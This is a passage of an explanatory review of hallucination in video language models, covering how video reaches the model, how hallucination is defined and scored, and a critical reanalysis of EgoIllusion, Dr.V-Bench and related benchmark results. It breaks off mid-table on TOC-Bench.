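# Perception and reasoning failures in video models: hallucination about objects, event order and past episodes

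## How video models work and what counts as a hallucination

A video model is a language model that takes frames from a video, and sometimes the sound, as input and answers in text. People use them to summarise recordings, find one moment in hours of footage and answer questions about what a camera recorded. The models sometimes give a fluent, plausible account of something that never happened, or report real events in the wrong order. Researchers call such answers hallucinations.

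Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) reported that models hallucinate less on questions about which objects appear than on questions about the order of events or about a past episode. They tested this with *EGOILLUSION*, a benchmark of questions about first-person video. Several explanations could fit these scores, including the obvious one that the models perceive well and reason badly. Telling the explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a video gets into a language model.

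### From video to answer

There are four stages between a video and an answer: frame sampling, a vision encoder, a projector and the language model itself.

Video models sample frames to limit computation. A camera typically records 24 or more frames a second, and a language model has to process each frame it receives as a string of tokens, the small units it also uses for text. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second and warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Each frame takes 66 tokens in low resolution and 258 otherwise, so a five-minute video with sound comes to roughly 30,000 tokens in low resolution and 90,000 otherwise. Many research set-ups instead cap the number of frames and spread them evenly over the video, however long it is. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) points out that even spacing can take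 many near-identical frames from a long static shot and very few from a short event.

In an imagined five-minute video of someone making soup, a kettle is in view on the counter throughout, and at some point the cook spends two seconds salting the water. If the model receives 32 evenly spaced frames, neighbouring frames are 300/32, or about 9.4, seconds apart. A two-second action that begins at an arbitrary moment then has a 2/9.4, or about 21%, chance of appearing in a frame, while the kettle appears in all 32. If a question asks about the order of two such actions and their timings are independent, both appear in the sampled frames less than 5% of the time. Sampling alone could therefore make a model do worse on questions about order than on questions about objects, even if it reasons equally well about both.

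Actions in real videos often leave traces, and a model can sometimes use these to infer the order of events. For example, a lid that was on the counter is later on the pot. Objects can appear and disappear within a second.

Missing frames do not explain every error. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, tested models on very brief events. They chose videos for such events, and 87.7% of the 609 events they timed lasted a second or less. When they gave the models eight frames per second, human reviewers judged that the frames held enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of 300 questions, depending on the model. The models still answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those questions correctly.

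Gemini models are also no longer limited to fixed sampling. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, September 2026) announced a mode in which the model searches the timeline, chooses which segments to load and raises the frame rate where needed. Doshi and Lučić report accuracy gains of up to 7%. One frame per second remains the default, so a Gemini model's test results depend partly on which mode the testers used.

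The vision encoder turns the chosen frames into numerical features. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A frame-centric encoder processes the frames mainly as separate pictures and relies on position markers to convey their order. A video-centric encoder computes features across several frames together, so the features can represent change as well as content. The difference matters for an action such as putting a lid on a pot, because the same frames in reverse order show someone taking the lid off. An encoder that processes each frame separately leaves the later stages to work out the direction from the position markers.

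Next, the projector converts the features into tokens that the language model can read, and usually compresses them. In one set-up that Han and colleagues tested, the encoder produced features for 16 time steps, each with a 16 by 16 grid of positions, which makes 4,096 features. The projector had to reduce these to 256 tokens. It could keep all 16 time steps and shrink each grid to 4 by 4, which loses spatial detail, or merge the time steps into four and shrink each grid to 8 by 8, which loses timing. A third common design, the Q-Former, uses a fixed number of learned queries to gather information from the whole set of features, with no guarantee that the time order is preserved.

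The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question's text and generates an answer. It also has priors, which are expectations learned in training about what usually appears or happens. For example, cooks usually salt the water before they serve the soup, so a model can answer a question about that order correctly without using the video. Correct answers from text alone are common enough that careful researchers measure them. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry problems with still images, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44% of one physics benchmark correctly with no image.

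### What counts as a hallucination

The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a video hallucination as output that is coherent and plausible in context but contradicts the observable evidence in the video. It divides hallucinations into dynamic distortion and content fabrication. In dynamic distortion, the video contains the relevant evidence, but the model misrepresents how it unfolds by reversing the order of events, misjudging how long something lasted, miscounting repetitions, or merging two people or two scenes into one. In content fabrication, the model makes a claim for which the video contains no clear evidence, based on the soundtrack or on a prior, such as the expectation that people in kitchens cook.

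If a model outputs "The person is standing up" for a video of a person sitting down, it has reversed a visible change, and the error is a distortion. The same output is a fabrication if the video shows neither movement.

The rule compares the answer with the full video, but the model receives only sampled frames. Suppose the person does sit down, but between two of those frames. Huang and colleagues' rule would still classify the answer as a distortion, although the model never received the movement and may have guessed. The survey describes the taxonomy as driven by mechanism and says that in distortions the model detects the entities correctly, but the rule cannot establish that. The rule is useful for describing wrong answers but weak for finding their causes.

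*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as a special case of error, meaning overconfident, plausible falsehoods. By this definition, a model that says it cannot tell has failed to answer but has not hallucinated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) instead defines hallucination as an error in the model's internal picture of the situation, so a model with the right picture can still make other kinds of mistake. Researchers use the term more loosely than either definition. An audit in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent hallucination papers define it as confident incorrectness.

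Video benchmarks use the term even more loosely. Seth and colleagues, following earlier benchmarks, report accuracy and treat lower accuracy as more hallucination. If the cook salted the water and a model answers "no" when asked whether she did, the answer counts as a hallucination even though the model invented nothing. A hallucination rate in this literature is usually the error rate on questions that researchers wrote to provoke hallucinations.

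### Three kinds of question

The comparison between objects, order and episodes involves three tasks, and the soup video can supply a question for each.

Object identification means saying whether an object is in the video, or which object it is, as in "Is there a kettle on the counter?" Benchmark questions often test more than this. For example, Seth and colleagues' object task includes the question "Did the person peel the potato with a knife?", which requires a model to recognize peeling as well as a knife.

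Temporal ordering means saying which of two or more events came first, as in "Did the cook salt the water before putting the lid on the pot?" Seth and colleagues' annotators wrote such questions by picking two events from a written list, ideally with four or five others between them, and joining the two with "before" or "after".

Episodic recall means answering a what, where, how or why question about a particular earlier moment, such as "Where did the cook put the peeler?" Many tests of episodic recall include false-premise questions, which presuppose something that never happened. For example, "Where did the cook put the grater?" has a false premise if the video contains no grater. The right response is to reject the premise. A model that names a drawer has answered as if the grater existed and given a made-up location.

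Seth and colleagues classify object identification as perception, by which they mean recognising actions, sounds and objects. They classify temporal ordering and episodic recall as reasoning, which they describe as using that information to infer, explain or decide. Classifying episodic recall as reasoning is debatable. Where the peeler went, for example, is a visible fact about one moment, so a model that registered that moment would have little left to infer.

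### Scores, chance and yes-bias

Researchers score these questions in three formats, and the same percentage means something different in each because guessing produces different scores. On yes/no questions, a program converts the response into "yes" or "no" and compares it with the key. Guessing scores 50% if half the true answers are yes. On four-option multiple-choice questions, guessing scores 25%. On open-ended questions, a second language model usually grades the answer against a reference, and guessing scores close to zero for most questions.

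The scoring rule can greatly change the chance level. Liu and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question as many times as it has options, shuffling the options each time, and give credit only if the model answers correctly every time. Someone guessing independently among four options would get credit for an average of one question in 256. A score of 20% is therefore well above chance under this rule, although it would be below the 25% chance level under ordinary scoring.

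A fair comparison also needs a human baseline, since people do not score 100% either. On *Moment-Video* they reached 84.3%. One way to allow for both is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and human performance a model covers:

(model score − chance level) / (human baseline − chance level)

Suppose people score 85% and a model scores 60%. On balanced yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, the model has covered 10 of the 35 points between chance and human performance, or 29%. On open-ended questions, where chance is near zero, it has covered about 71%. Two tasks with equal raw scores can therefore differ widely after correcting for chance, and a gap in raw scores can disappear or reverse.

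Yes/no questions are also subject to yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the video shows. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures it on still images with pairs of nearly identical prompts, one whose true answer is yes and one whose true answer is no. Its most direct measure is the model's share of yes answers minus the share of questions whose true answer is yes. On a balanced set, where half the true answers are yes, a model that answers yes 80% of the time has a bias of 30 percentage points. A model that always answers yes scores 50% on a balanced set, 100% if every true answer is yes and 0% if every true answer is no. The bias alone can therefore create a gap in accuracy between two tasks if one has a larger share of questions whose true answer is no.

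Models can be biased towards either yes or no. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found that Video-ChatGPT-7B said yes far too often, with a difference of 37.3 from the true share of yes answers, while models in the Qwen and Claude series said it too rarely, with differences of about −17 to −20.

### Why perception and reasoning are hard to separate

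To answer a question about the order of two events, a model must register both before it can compare them. Suppose a model registers any given event 80% of the time, compares events perfectly, and guesses whenever it has missed one. On balanced yes/no questions about a single event, it scores 90%. On balanced questions about the order of two events, it registers both only 64% of the time and scores 82%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from missed events, since the model makes no errors in comparing them.

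Wrong answers that look like reasoning failures can start with misperception. *Perception First* (2026) examined 47 errors by a video model and found that the written reasoning was almost always valid but rested on a misperceived premise. In one example from *VIDEOP2R* (2025), a Qwen model confused the top pocket of a backpack with its main compartment and carried the mistake through to its answer. Written reasoning is only partial evidence of what caused an error, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

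A model can also have much of the evidence it needs and still answer wrongly. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) tested eight models on comparisons between two things in a still image. When a model's direct answer was wrong, its own separate descriptions of the two things led to the right answer 66.3% of the time. Comparing the descriptions raised accuracy by 15.6%, while enlarged crops of the two things raised it by only 1.1%.

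A cleaner test replaces the picture with a correct written description. *Lost in Perception* does this for physics and geometry problems, and attributes the improvement to removing perception errors. The errors that remain must have another cause. The method is harder to apply to video, because a description that lists events in sequence largely gives away the answer to a question about their order.

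### Candidate explanations

Eight explanations could account for a higher error rate on event order and past episodes than on objects. They can all be true at once, and a low benchmark score is compatible with any of them. They predict different results when researchers change the video, the question or the model.

- Evidence never sampled. The event fell between frames. Errors should concentrate on brief events and fall as the frames get denser.
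- Evidence not encoded. The frames show the event, but the encoder's features do not represent it. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on those features, should fail to recover the order, and extra frames should help little.
- Evidence lost in transfer. The encoder represents the event, but the projector discards it or passes it on in a form the language model cannot use. A probe on the encoder should succeed where the full model fails, and a different projector should help.
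- Priors override the evidence. Errors should lean towards what usually happens, and accuracy should drop when someone edits a video so that events occur in an unusual order.
- Evidence bound to the wrong event. Binding means attaching the right subject, action and moment to one another; in a case from *Clue Matters* (2026), a model attached a jersey number to the wrong person. Wrong answers should consist of things that really are in the video, and similar people or repeated actions should make them more frequent.
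- Errors compound over several steps. Four steps at 90% accuracy each give only 66%, so accuracy should fall as questions need more steps, even if no single step is hard. *PerceptionComp* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 models' failures most often began at the third step (40%) and seldom at the first (5%).
- Weak reasoning over correct evidence. The model has registered both events and still compares them wrongly. Errors should persist when it has described each event and its timing correctly.
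- Artefacts of measurement. The tasks differ in format, chance level or balance of yes and no answers. The gap should shrink, or change direction, once researchers equalise these.

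## The EgoIllusion benchmark, where the gap was reported

Seth and colleagues released EgoIllusion in August 2025. They collected 8,000 questions on about 1,400 first-person videos, tested ten models and concluded that the models hallucinated less on perception than on reasoning. Their main example was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they named the best model overall. It answered 68.1% of object identification questions correctly, 60.8% of temporal ordering questions and 51.4% of episodic recall questions.

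These scores are out of date. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro on September 29, 2025, before Seth and colleagues published the benchmark that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The other proprietary model they tested was GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The rest were open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoCaptioner*, cite EgoIllusion as evidence that hallucinations about object interactions persist. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAVU*, used the benchmark to test a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 56.3% overall and 60.4% after extra training on first-person video. They don't report scores for the separate tasks, so their result doesn't show how large the gap between tasks is for that model.

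### Videos, questions and scoring

The videos come from four existing collections of first-person footage, and most last between 30 seconds and five minutes. Seth and colleagues kept videos in which the activity changes, such as a person preparing, cooking and serving a meal, and dropped those in which someone stirs a pot for several minutes. They also chose scenes with partly hidden objects, which makes objects harder to identify than in ordinary footage and may shrink any gap between the object tasks and the others.

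Each video came with a narration, a written list of the camera wearer's actions in order. An audio model listed the sounds, and GPT-4o listed the objects visible in selected frames so that the question writers also knew about objects nobody touched. People corrected these lists, and five master's and doctoral students wrote the questions from them over four weeks. When reviewers checked 1,000 questions, agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

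There are six tasks. Three of them are object identification, temporal ordering and episodic recall. The others are:

- Hand-object interaction, which is about whether a physical action took place ("Did the person carry the timber?").
- Object state change, which is about whether an action was completed or undone ("Did the person put down the blender jar after taking it?").
- Sound recognition, which is about the soundtrack ("Did you hear the sound of the cash register?").

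Five of the tasks use yes/no questions, and only episodic recall is open-ended. A language model first judges whether an open-ended response implies that the object in question was present, and a separate step then assesses whether the response is factually correct. Seth and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and also Gemini to reduce bias. They do not explain how the two judgments combine into one accuracy figure.

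GPT-4o helped to prepare the questions, took the test and graded some of the answers. It had the highest score on object identification, 73.9%, and helping to prepare the questions may have contributed to that. If GPT-4o missed an object when listing what was visible, and nobody corrected the list, the answer key could treat the object as absent. GPT-4o might then miss the object again when answering and be marked correct.

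For the human baseline, three people with a background in computer vision answered questions from the benchmark in random order and averaged 86.1%. Their answers correlated at 0.58, which Seth and colleagues call moderate agreement. This is close to the correlation of about 0.52 expected if people answer balanced yes/no questions with 86% accuracy and make their mistakes independently. Faulty questions that misled all three people in the same way would push the correlation higher. The comparison is approximate because some questions were open-ended.

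Seth and colleagues do not report how many frames each model received, so some wrong answers may concern actions that fell between frames.

### How the questions provoke hallucinations

The question writers used three methods to provoke hallucinations.

In EgoIllusion, prompt injection means putting a false premise into a question by asking about something that is not in the video. Security researchers usually use the term for hiding instructions in a model's input. Seth and colleagues give the example of changing "Where did the person leave their keys?" to "Why did the person leave their hat?" for a video with no hat. A quarter of the benchmark uses this method.

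Adversarial sampling, which accounts for half the benchmark, replaces a true detail with a plausible false one. For object identification, the writers replaced an object in the video with one that suits the scene but never appears, such as carrots in a video of someone cooking eggs. For hand-object interaction, they were instructed to change the action, such as from picking up an object to throwing it.

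The remaining quarter of the benchmark uses temporal manipulation, in which some "before" and "after" questions reverse the order of two real events.

### What the published scores show

The table below gives the published human and Gemini scores, with a mean for each task calculated from the published model scores. There are 11 sets of model scores because Seth and colleagues tested one of the ten models in two sizes. Only four of the models could process sound.

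| Task | Classified as | Questions | Human score (%) | Model mean (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identification | Perception | 2,000 | 88.4 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Object state change | Perception | 1,000 | 91.1 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Sound recognition | Perception | 1,000 | 86.3 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Temporal ordering | Reasoning | 2,000 | 86.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Hand-object interaction | Reasoning | 1,000 | 84.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
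| Episodic recall | Reasoning | 1,000 | 80.1 | 52.7 | 51.4 |

The gap between object identification and temporal ordering averages 1.9 points, compared with 7.3 for Gemini. Six of the 11 sets of scores are higher on temporal ordering than on object identification. The medians are almost equal, at 60.5% for objects and 60.8% for order.

The average combines large differences in both directions. GPT-4o scored 26.4 points lower on order than on objects, and MiniCPM 22.2 points lower. ImageBind-LLM scored 12.7 points higher on order, and Qwen2.5-VL 11.0 points higher. With 2,000 questions per task, the sampling error in such a difference is about three points either way, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The four models with the highest object scores, GPT-4o, MiniCPM, Gemini and VideoLlama3, all did worse on order. This could mean that a gap appears once a model identifies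 objects well, but choosing models by object score also favours those whose object scores are high relative to their other scores.

The gap between object identification and episodic recall is more consistent. Nine of the 11 sets of scores are lower on episodic recall, and the means differ by 7.5 points.

The broader claim about perception and reasoning depends on which tasks count as perception and which as reasoning. Seth and colleagues count recognising actions as perception, but they classify hand-object interaction, which tests action recognition, as reasoning. They classify object state change as perception, although its questions often involve a sequence of two actions. Under their classification, the models did slightly better on the three reasoning tasks, averaging 57.3%, than on the three perception tasks, averaging 55.6%. Leaving out sound, which most of the models could not process,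 makes the two groups almost equal. If hand-object interaction and object state change switch categories, perception averages 57.6% and reasoning 55.3%.

To support their claim, Seth and colleagues compare object identification and sound recognition with temporal ordering and episodic recall. They leave out the two tasks whose classification is most doubtful.

Two of the published numbers also conflict:

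- The text gives Gemini 58.3% on sound recognition, while the results table gives 52.5%. With 58.3%, Gemini's average on objects and sounds is 7.1 points above its average on order and episodes. With 52.5%, the difference is 4.2 points. Gemini's published overall score of 59.4% fits the higher number better: its six task scores average 58.5% with the table's figure and 59.5% with the text's.
- GPT-4o has 47.5% on temporal ordering in the main results, but 59.7% on temporal manipulation in a second table, where the other models' scores match their temporal ordering scores. If 59.7% is correct, the average gap between objects and order falls from 1.9 points to 0.7.

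The conference version keeps both conflicts. A poster by Seth and colleagues repeats the figures from the main results, 52.5% and 47.5%, but this does not establish that they are correct.

### Allowing for human performance and guessing

People also did worse on episodic recall than on objects, so part of the gap in raw scores may come from harder questions. There are two simple ways to allow for this. One is to subtract the model score from the human score, which gives the shortfall in points. The other is to calculate how much of the distance between guessing and human performance the models cover. For object identification, with chance at 50%, that is:

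(60.2 − 50) / (88.4 − 50) = 10.2 / 38.4 = 27%

| Task | Mean shortfall (points) | Mean share covered | Gemini shortfall (points) | Gemini share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identification | 28.2 | 27% | 20.3 | 47% |
| Temporal ordering | 28.1 | 23% | 25.7 | 30% |
| Episodic recall | 27.4 | 9% | 28.7 | 5% |

By the first method, the average gap between tasks disappears, because models score about 28 points below people on all three. By the second, episodic recall is much worse than the other two. Gemini does best on objects and worst on episodes by either method, so harder questions don't fully explain its gap.

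The methods give different results because people's lead over guessing is smaller on some tasks than on others. People score 38.4 points above the 50% expected from guessing on objects, but only 30.1 points above it on episodes. A shortfall of about 28 points is therefore 73% of the human lead on objects and 91% on episodes. Both measures are useful. The shortfall is how many more questions out of 100 people get right than the models do, while the share is how much of people's advantage over guessing the models have.

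The choice makes little difference for objects and order, because their shortfalls are nearly identical and their shares are only four percentage points apart. If GPT-4o's score on order is 59.7%, the share for order rises to 26%, compared with 27% for objects.

For episodic recall, the second method depends heavily on the chance level, which nobody knows. The calculation above puts it at 50%, but the task is open-ended. If guessing scored zero, the models would cover 52.7 / 80.1, or 66%, of the distance to human performance, and episodic recall would be their best task of the three. Episodic recall looks better than object identification if the chance level is below about 43%, and worse if it is higher.

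The true level may still be close to 50%, because many of the questions have false premises. A model that always answers that the action never happened would get all of those right, so if they made up half the questions, it would score 50% without using the video. Seth and colleagues do not state what proportion of the questions have false premises.

Seven of the 11 scores are between 50.1% and 52.1%, a narrow range for open-ended questions answered by such different models. This could happen if half the questions had false premises, the score mostly depended on whether a model accepted the premise, and most models accepted nearly every premise. The low scores would then reflect a failure to reject false premises and would be little evidence of whether the models remembered real events. Separate scores for true and false premises would show whether this guess is right.

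### Each task has its own provocation

Another problem with the comparison is that the tasks differ in how their questions try to provoke a hallucination. Seth and colleagues report scores by task in one table and by provocation method in another. Ten sets of scores appear in both tables, and in all but GPT-4o's, the score for the temporal ordering task is identical to the score for the temporal manipulation method. For example, the larger LLaVA-OneVision model scores 67.5% on both, and MiniCPM scores 47.3%. Temporal ordering and temporal manipulation also each make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they are almost certainly the same 2,000 questions under two names.

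The other methods also seem to be used for particular tasks. In the failed questions that Seth and colleagues print, the episodic ones use prompt injection, while those about objects, hand-object interaction and state changes use adversarial sampling. The scores do not follow this division exactly, because VideoLlama3's 66.0% on adversarial sampling is higher than its score on any single task and so cannot be an average over whole tasks.

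A low score on order could therefore mean that models are bad at ordering events, or that they are more easily misled by a question that reverses two real events than by one that names an absent object. A low score on episodes could come from poor recall, the false premises or the open-ended format. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because it never varies one factor while holding the others fixed. A fairer test would ask about the same absent grater in two ways, "Did the cook use a grater?" and "Where did the cook put the grater?", and would also use false premises in questions about order.

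The wording of a question alone can change scores substantially. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test with still images, found that models averaged 97.36% on plain questions about whether an object was present and 72.76% on questions with a false premise. This gap of almost 25 points is larger than the 16.7-point gap between Gemini's scores on objects and episodes in EgoIllusion. The two benchmarks use different models and materials, so the comparison is only rough. But a false premise can produce a gap as large as the one that Seth and colleagues attribute to reasoning.

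### Bias towards yes

Seth and colleagues also counted how often Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM wrongly answered "yes" and how often they wrongly answered "no" to yes/no questions. Wrong "yes" answers were more common across the tasks, including object identification and temporal ordering. The researchers concluded that the models were biased toward answering "yes."

That conclusion is only safe if about half the true answers are yes. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong whatever the true answer is. If the true answer is no for 700 of 1,000 questions, the model gives 210 wrong yeses and 90 wrong noes, although it has no preference for yes. For object identification and hand-object interaction, the writers' instructions call for equal numbers of yes and no answers, so the finding of yes-bias is well supported for those tasks. The instructions for temporal ordering don't require this balance.

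An imbalance could also distort the scores on order. If 65% of the correct answers were yes, a model that always said yes would score 65%. This might explain the odd result that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 67.5% on order while Gemini scored 60.8%. The smaller model may also really have been better at these questions. Knowing how many of the correct answers are yes, and how often each model said yes, would show which explanation is more likely.

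A bias toward answering yes cannot explain VideoLlama2's scores of 41.2% on objects, 40.2% on hand-object interaction and 38.9% on order. On the balanced tasks, always answering yes would score 50%, and guessing would score within about two or three points of that. Many of VideoLlama2's responses may have contained no clear yes or no and been counted as wrong. Excluding this model barely changes the average gap between objects and order, which becomes 1.8 points.

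In a smaller experiment with 200 clips, Seth and colleagues tested whether models used the video and audio. They made paired versions by replacing the main object in a question with a random one or by adding unrelated sounds to the clip. A model got credit only if it answered both versions correctly. All four models scored below 50%, and they did worse with added sounds than with replaced objects. Seth and colleagues took this as a sign that the models relied on language priors.

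Guessing on pairs of yes/no questions earns 25%, so scores below 50% are less striking than they look. A bias toward answering yes could also produce the result, even if priors had no effect. A model that always answers yes fails every pair in which the original object was in the video and its random replacement was not.

### Why perception errors can dominate

Seth and colleagues also read 1,000 wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM and sorted them by type. Perception errors were the largest category, at 48.6% for Gemini and 43.7% for MiniCPM. They concluded that the models struggled to perceive what was in the videos, and that logical and procedural errors also made up a substantial share.

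This is consistent with the claim that models do worse on reasoning, because that claim is about how often models fail on each task, while the sorting is about why they fail. Gemini got about 32% of object questions and 39% of order questions wrong. If perception caused half the errors on both tasks, it would be the main cause of error on each, and Gemini would still do worse on order.

Questions about order also leave more room for perception errors, since a model has to register two events. Seth and colleagues illustrate this with a video in which someone opens a house door before a car horn sounds. The model got the order wrong. It also made mistakes about single events in the video, wrongly answering that the person had not opened the car door and that a phone had rung in the car. The benchmark would count the wrong order as a reasoning failure, although the model was already wrong about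 which events had happened.

The example also shows an error that yes-bias does not explain. The model said no when asked whether the door opened before the horn and yes when asked whether it opened after. Both answers are wrong but consistent with each other, as they would be if the model had the two events in the wrong order.

The published totals do not show how many of the errors on order and episodes came from perception. The sample was spread evenly over the six tasks, so half the errors came from tasks that Seth and colleagues classify as perception. They attributed 48.6% of Gemini's errors to perception. Those could be almost all the errors on the perception tasks and none on the reasoning tasks, or they could include up to 97% of the errors on the reasoning tasks. A breakdown by task would narrow this range.

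The categories are also unclear. Seth and colleagues define spatial, factual, procedural and logical errors, but not perception errors. Their definition of logical errors includes confusing "before" with "after". But a model that never registered one of the two events could give the same wrong answer as a model that registered both and compared them badly, so the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

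A later result gives a little more evidence that perception affects how well models answer questions about order. *EgoAVU*, by Seth and colleagues, divides four-option questions about order by whether they concern objects, actions or sounds. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 64.7% on objects, 43.5% on actions and 36.2% on sounds. All of these questions require a model to work out an order, so the differences may come from what it had to perceive. But other models did not show the same pattern. MiniCPM-o did worst on objects, at 25.0%, the score expected from guessing.

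## Object and temporal errors across other benchmarks

The gap between scores on objects and on event order also appears outside EgoIllusion, and it can be much larger than the 1.9-point average there. *Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, and all of them scored lower on the sequence of events than on objects, by an average of 14.3 points. People also scored 9.0 points lower on sequence than on objects, so more than half of the models' gap comes from questions that are harder for people too.

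### Time and reasoning in Dr.V-Bench

Luo and colleagues' benchmark, Dr.V-Bench, has 10,000 questions about 4,974 videos. They took existing questions from 15 public datasets, sorted them into 14 types and had GPT-4o write new wrong answers designed to tempt a model. The types fall into three levels:

- Perceptive: objects, colours, numbers, locations, spatial relations and written text.
- Temporal: actions, changing attributes such as speed or direction, relations between events, and the sequence of events.
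- Cognitive: predicting what happens next, counterfactuals, and explaining events from context or from background knowledge.

Every type has the same mix of formats: 60% multiple choice, 30% yes/no and 10% caption questions, in which the model picks the right details for a caption. Random guessing would score about 32.5% on each type, or slightly more on changing attributes, where some questions have only three options. Raw scores are therefore easier to compare across types than in EgoIllusion, where the chance level on episodic recall is unknown.

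The table gives the published scores for people and GPT-4o on seven of the types. The last column shows GPT-4o's improvement over guessing as a share of the human improvement over guessing.

| Type | Level | Human score (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Shortfall (points) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Perceptive | 98.5 | 81.3 | 17.3 | 74% |
| Action | Temporal | 90.1 | 72.6 | 17.5 | 70% |
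| Sequence of events | Temporal | 89.6 | 68.8 | 20.8 | 64% |
| Changing attribute | Temporal | 89.2 | 60.8 | 28.4 | 50% |
| Prediction | Cognitive | 96.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 66% |
| Counterfactual | Cognitive | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 | 71% |
| Explanation from context | Cognitive | 99.5 | 86.0 | 13.5 | 80% |

GPT-4o scored 12.5 points lower on sequence than on objects, but it trailed people by only 3.5 points more on sequence. Changing attributes are a clearer weakness. One question in this category asks which direction some athletes are running. A model only has to register a movement to answer it, without putting any events in order.

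In Luo and colleagues' results table, all ten models average lowest on the temporal level when each question type is weighted equally, though they write that the cognitive level has the lowest average scores. GPT-4o's shortfall, averaged over types, is 16.0 points on perceptive questions, 16.9 on cognitive ones and 22.0 on temporal ones. Its best result is on explaining events from context, a cognitive type, and eight of the ten models did better on this type than on objects. These results don't fit the explanation that models perceive well and reason badly, because the cognitive questions should then be the hardest.

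Models may get some explanation questions right by relying on prior knowledge. One of the source questions asks why some babies looked at a boy, and "curious" is a plausible answer whatever the video shows. The scores therefore support only the conclusion that models do badly on questions about time, and that a question is not hard for them merely because it asks for an inference.

A similar pattern appears among questions from a single source dataset. The multiple-choice questions about objects, actions and what a person will do next all come from STAR, a collection of questions about real-world videos. GPT-4o scored 83.6% on objects, 74.4% on actions and 75.3% on what comes next. All ten models did worse on actions than on objects, and nine did better at predicting an action than at recognising one shown in the video. The prediction questions may be easier, since people also did better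 on them than on action questions across the whole benchmark.

Only 200 of the 10,000 questions are about sequence, and GPT-4o's results on them vary widely by format. It scored 75.5% on the 120 multiple-choice questions and 58.1% on the 60 yes/no questions, where the sampling error is about 13 points either way. A much larger set of 1,500 questions covers relations between events, including some about order, such as what a woman did before she slid off something. GPT-4o scored 75.2% on all 1,500 and people scored 96.5%, a gap of 21.3 points that is close to the one on sequence.

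Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of format alone by asking the same 1,000 questions in all three formats. GPT-4o scored 86.5% on yes/no, 77.2% on multiple choice and 72.1% on captions. This 14.4-point range is larger than GPT-4o's gap between objects and sequence. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4o scored 73% on yes/no and 70% on multiple choice, so guessing accounts for most of the difference between those two formats. These differences are another reason for caution about EgoIllusion's mix of formats.

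### Earlier benchmarks and paired questions

Researchers had built several video hallucination benchmarks before Dr.V-Bench. Three of the best known date from 2024:

- VideoHallucer has yes/no questions in five categories, including one for objects and their relations and one for time.
- VidHal has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about objects, actions, relations, attributes and time.
- VidHalluc has about 9,000 questions on 5,000 videos. According to *CounterVid* (2026), it tests actions, the order of events and changes of scene, and its formats include sorting events. It has no category for objects, so it cannot show a gap between objects and order.

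VideoHallucer's scoring reduces the effect of yes-bias. Each test pairs a basic question with a hallucination question, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*). For the soup video, the two questions might be whether there is a kettle on the counter and whether there is a toaster. A model that always answers yes scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random scores 25% on pairs.

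A paired score can be well below accuracy on single questions, because a pair counts only when both answers are correct. If a model gets a share *s* of the pairs right, its accuracy on single questions is between *s* and (1 + *s*)/2, since each remaining pair has at most one correct answer. Cai and colleagues measured a paired score of 52.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its accuracy on single questions could be anywhere from 52% to 76%. Two older models, Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, scored 27.9% and 26.4%, barely above guessing. These scores are averages over the five categories, so they do not show whether pairs about time were harder than pairs about objects.

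Pairing questions would be especially useful for testing event order, because asking about both "before" and "after" distinguishes a model that tends to answer yes from one that consistently reverses the order, as in EgoIllusion's example of the door and the car horn.

Overall scores also vary too much between benchmarks to give a general hallucination rate. In a table compiled by Huang and colleagues, the best result on EgoIllusion is Gemini's 59.4%, while GPT-4o reaches 79.1% on MESH and 91.93% on EventHallusion, two other video hallucination benchmarks. Comparisons between categories are more informative within the same benchmark and model.

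### Newer models on TOC-Bench

*TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, May 2026) reports scores by category for 23 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no Claude models.

The benchmark tests whether models can follow particular objects through a video. Chen and colleagues used tracking software to record when each object appeared, disappeared or went behind something, and generated questions from these timelines. They then tried to remove questions that a model could answer without following events in time, by discarding any that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer without the video, from single frames or from shuffled frames. This left 17,900 of 45,527 questions. After people checked a sample of 3,000, the final benchmark had 2,323 questions on 1,951 videos.

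People scored 89.3% overall. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 47.1%, and guessing would score 30.4%. The table shows five of the ten categories. In the first two, the model chooses between two opposing statements.

| Question | Chance (%) | Human score (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 share covered | Gemini share covered |
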